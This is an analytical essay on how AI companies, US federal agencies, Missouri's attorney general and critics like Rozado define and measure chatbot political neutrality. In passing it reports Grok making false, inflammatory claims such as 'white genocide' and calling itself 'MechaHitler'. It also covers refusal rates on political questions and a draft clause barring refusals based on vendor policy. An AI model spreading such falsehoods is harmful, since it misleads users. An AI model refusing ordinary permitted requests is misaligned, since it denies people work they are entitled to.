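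However, the test was probably harder for OpenAI's models because it drew on a list of faults that OpenAI had already seen in them. OpenAI says that it built the evaluation to train its models as well as test them, which would explain the newer models' better scores without any strategic choice. It also published the finding about liberal prompts, which its conservative critics could use. It is harder to explain why OpenAI left out competitors' models, because running 500 prompts on Claude and Gemini would have cost very little.

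A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) called the company "a leader in political bias evaluations" but included no new scores, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI's newer models are better or worse than GPT-5 on political bias.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published its paired-prompt test even though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both scored slightly higher on even-handedness than either Claude model. This is the best counterexample to the suspicion that companies publish only the tests they win. A cynic could reply that losing by two or three points does Anthropic little harm and makes the test look honest, especially when OpenAI's and Meta's models do worse than Claude.

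But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on another measure, acknowledging opposing perspectives in 46% of its responses, 12 points more than the next company's model. If Anthropic had chosen its definition to get a good result, it would probably have made this its main measure, but it treated even-handedness as primary. It also published its prompts, so Phan and colleagues could run them on other models. Its 99% scores from October 2026 are less reassuring because it gave fewer details with them.

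In *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), the announcement of its Llama 4 models, Meta wrote that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. On Meta's own set of debated political and social topics, Llama 4 refused under 2% of requests, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok did.

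Grok's rate is a strange reference point, because matching a competitor doesn't make a model neutral. Later that year, Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% of the requests in Anthropic's test and had by far the lowest score for even-handedness. Meta's figure could still be accurate, since the questions differed and the settings may have too. But the gap suggests that a model can look much better on its own developer's questions than on someone else's.

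xAI has described its aim as making Grok "maximally truth-seeking". In 2025 it published instructions that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Like Wikipedia's due weight, this is a reasonable standard for factual questions but not for value questions. It also has no question set, counting rule or reference point, so nobody can show that Grok fails it on such questions.

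*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that xAI's model card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias, while the updated card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Dropping a measure because it gave a bad result would strongly suggest that a company chooses its definition of neutrality strategically. The omission alone doesn't show that xAI did this, since companies also shorten model cards for other reasons.

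### The executive order and its versions

The US federal government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to federal agencies, explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum it issued in December 2025.

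The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate on factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

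The word "intentionally" makes the rule close to what Patten calls neutrality of aim. A model with an unintended lean from its training data seems to satisfy the rule. The exception for judgments that users can see resembles Fisher and colleagues' output transparency.

OMB requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. Agencies may also ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias evaluations, and OMB gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of an evaluation method. The minimum requirements don't include a bias score, and OMB doesn't supply a question set, counting rule or reference point. An agency that wants to measure neutrality therefore has to choose an operational definition itself or accept the vendor's.

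Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the wording changed as they did. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause under which a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. The clause applies to what the model does, regardless of the developer's intent.

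The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a clause in March 2026 called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but omitted the exception for judgments that users request or can see. It also barred models from refusing to produce outputs because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The table applies the three texts to four imaginary models.

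| Model | OMB's memorandum | Department of Energy's clause | GSA's March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left by default, though nobody intended it | Probably passes | Fails | Depends on GSA's own tests |
| Leans right because of an instruction that users can read | Arguably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Writes a partisan speech when a user asks for one | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Declines all political questions because of the vendor's policy | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails |

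All three texts implement the same order, but they give different results for three of the four models. The Department of Energy's version is the easiest to test because a tester can observe a model's default responses but not its developer's intentions.

### Who runs the government's tests

Under the Department of Energy's clause, the contractor tests its own model for bias, using prompt pairs "where feasible", and gives the government a summary of the results on request. The clause describes the test questions as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it isn't clear who chooses them. If a contractor doesn't correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

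Hickok criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. She argues that companies can tune their models to popular benchmarks and that independent experts should do the testing. She also objects that agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency.

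GSA's draft lets the government run its own benchmarks at any time without disclosing the questions or the method. In August, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked GSA to remove the neutrality requirement. They argued that because the requirement is undefined, the government could decide for itself which models comply and pressure developers to suit a particular administration's politics.

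It is sensible for GSA, like Forum AI, to keep its questions secret, but secrecy about its definition is much harder to defend. If GSA published its counting rule and reference point in advance, it could no longer pick a measure after seeing which company had failed.

GSA revised the clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the revision dropped the ban on refusals and required GSA to reveal its benchmarks if it relied on a finding of bias to act against a contractor. It also made the neutrality duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance instead of making "commercial efforts". CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that most contractors use or integrate other companies' models and can't guarantee their neutrality. Will (2026) reported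 in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also raised concerns about the draft.

GSA issued the clause around 1 October, before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and included some of the changes industry groups had requested.

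The choice of examples is the clearest sign of strategy in these texts. The executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma and gives no right-wing example in the same sentence. OMB left the DEI example out of its version, while GSA put it back in March and removed it again in June. Without the example, the rule as written applies to a model that favours either side.

Enforcement can still be one-sided. Hickok writes that a coalition including her own organisation warned OMB about Grok's false and inflammatory claims, such as that of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but that the administration kept expanding Grok's use. Her examples, mostly violations of the truth-seeking principle, suggest weak enforcement. Showing that enforcement favours one side would require a case in which the government punished another company for something similar.

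### The Missouri letters

Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey used a definition of neutrality without stating it. On 23 June 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. In July, Bailey sent letters to four of the companies behind the chatbots, demanding documents and citing Missouri's law against deceptive business practices.

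| Chatbot | Donald Trump's rank | Letter to the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Last | Yes |
| Gemini | Last | Yes |
| Meta AI | Last | Yes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Refused to rank | Yes |
| Grok | First | No |
| DeepSeek | First | No |

In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had ranked Trump last and that one had refused to answer. But in the test that the letter cites, Copilot was the one that refused. Microsoft therefore had to explain a ranking that its chatbot had never given. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, also lists Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers", although it names only the other three as ranking Trump last.

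The office treated the refusal as a fault, at least in effect. The misattribution may have been a clerical error in four similar letters. Even without it, the letter mentions the refusal as part of the evidence against the industry, and the company still got a demand for documents although its chatbot had declined to rank the presidents.

The question requires a value judgment about how Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem compares with his remarks after the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Bailey treated it as a matter of "objective historical facts" and apparently counted any ranking as neutral if it didn't put Trump last. If neutrality means refusing to rank, Copilot gave the most neutral answer. The chatbots' sharp disagreement gives little reason to think the question has one obvious answer.

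Only the companies whose chatbots had not put Trump first got letters. That may have been strategic, but someone who sincerely believed that Trump had the best record would also see nothing to correct in Grok's answer. A better test would be whether the office objects when a chatbot unfairly ranks a Democrat last. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that xAI had received no letter, even though anyone worried about chatbots and antisemitism should be concerned that Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

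Platformer also quotes two legal scholars. Genevieve Lakier argues that an attorney general can't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's product ranks a president. Evelyn Douek adds that such letters can work without a court victory, because companies may prefer to appease the official. Bailey's strongest argument is that companies advertise their chatbots as free of bias and consumers rely on that. But a court can hardly test a promise of neutrality that doesn't define neutrality. A specific claim, such as a 99% score on a named test, would be much easier to prove false.

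The Media Research Center's record is more consistent than Bailey's letters. NewsBusters' *Meta, Google, Microsoft, More* (2025) criticized five of six chatbots for hedging when asked to name Israel's capital. For NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, the center's researchers asked chatbots to answer in one word whether various leaders were good, and reported that DeepSeek wouldn't answer about Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong. The center evidently prefers direct answers in general. That preference may be sincere, but one-word answers also make any lean look as strong as possible.

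### Rozado's index and other critics

Critics can reduce the suspicion of strategy by using several measures at once. David Rozado did this for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested 20 chatbot models in four ways:

1. He compared their wording with speeches in the US Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans.
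2. A model labelled their policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
3. A model rated how positively they wrote about 290 public figures on the left and right.
4. They took three political orientation tests, ten times each.

He then put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B was the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased. All the models leaned left on average.

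Rozado put the four results on a common scale by converting them to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the tested models. A z-score of 0 therefore means that a model is average, not that it is neutral. Readers can use the index to rank models, but they need the four separate results to see how far each model leans.

The ranking also depends on which measures go into the average. Suppose higher z-scores mean a stronger lean to the left. Model P scores 1 on the congressional phrases and 0 on the other three measures, while Model Q scores 0.2 on all four. P's average is 0.25 and Q's is 0.2, so Q looks less biased. Removing the phrases lowers P's average to 0 and leaves Q's at 0.2, which reverses the order. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

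He also explains that the phrase measure may not have a neutral zero, because the Democrats' typical phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones like "balanced budget". To check the measure, he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. This is good evidence that the measure puts texts in roughly the right order from left to right, but it doesn't establish where the centre is.

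Rozado's conclusion suits a conservative think tank, but there is little other evidence that his choice was strategic. He used methods with different weaknesses, published his prompts and the models' answers, and described the limits of his ranking. The results of his four methods agree, which is better evidence of a general lean to the left than any one result would be. They are weaker evidence about today's models, since the ones he tested are about two years old.

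His recommendations also go beyond his index, which doesn't measure refusals or whether a model helps both sides equally well. He wants models to present balanced perspectives and avoid taking sides on "lawful normative issues" that divide people along party lines. This combines refusal to rank with the version of deference to law that treats every lawful view as open. Like Hickok, who criticizes the same industry from a very different political position, he wants independent organisations to monitor the models, because he thinks developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own neutrality.

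Other critics have each used a single definition. Arctotherium used forced choices to test whether models weigh persons equally, Bruinsma and colleagues compared models with party positions, and the Washington Post counted which side's arguments appeared. Each definition is defensible, but the published results can mislead as a group even when every critic chooses a definition sincerely and reports the result accurately. Suppose 20 critics each test the same model by a different definition, it passes 15 of the tests, and only the five critics who found bias publish. Readers then see the five failures and none of the 15 passes.
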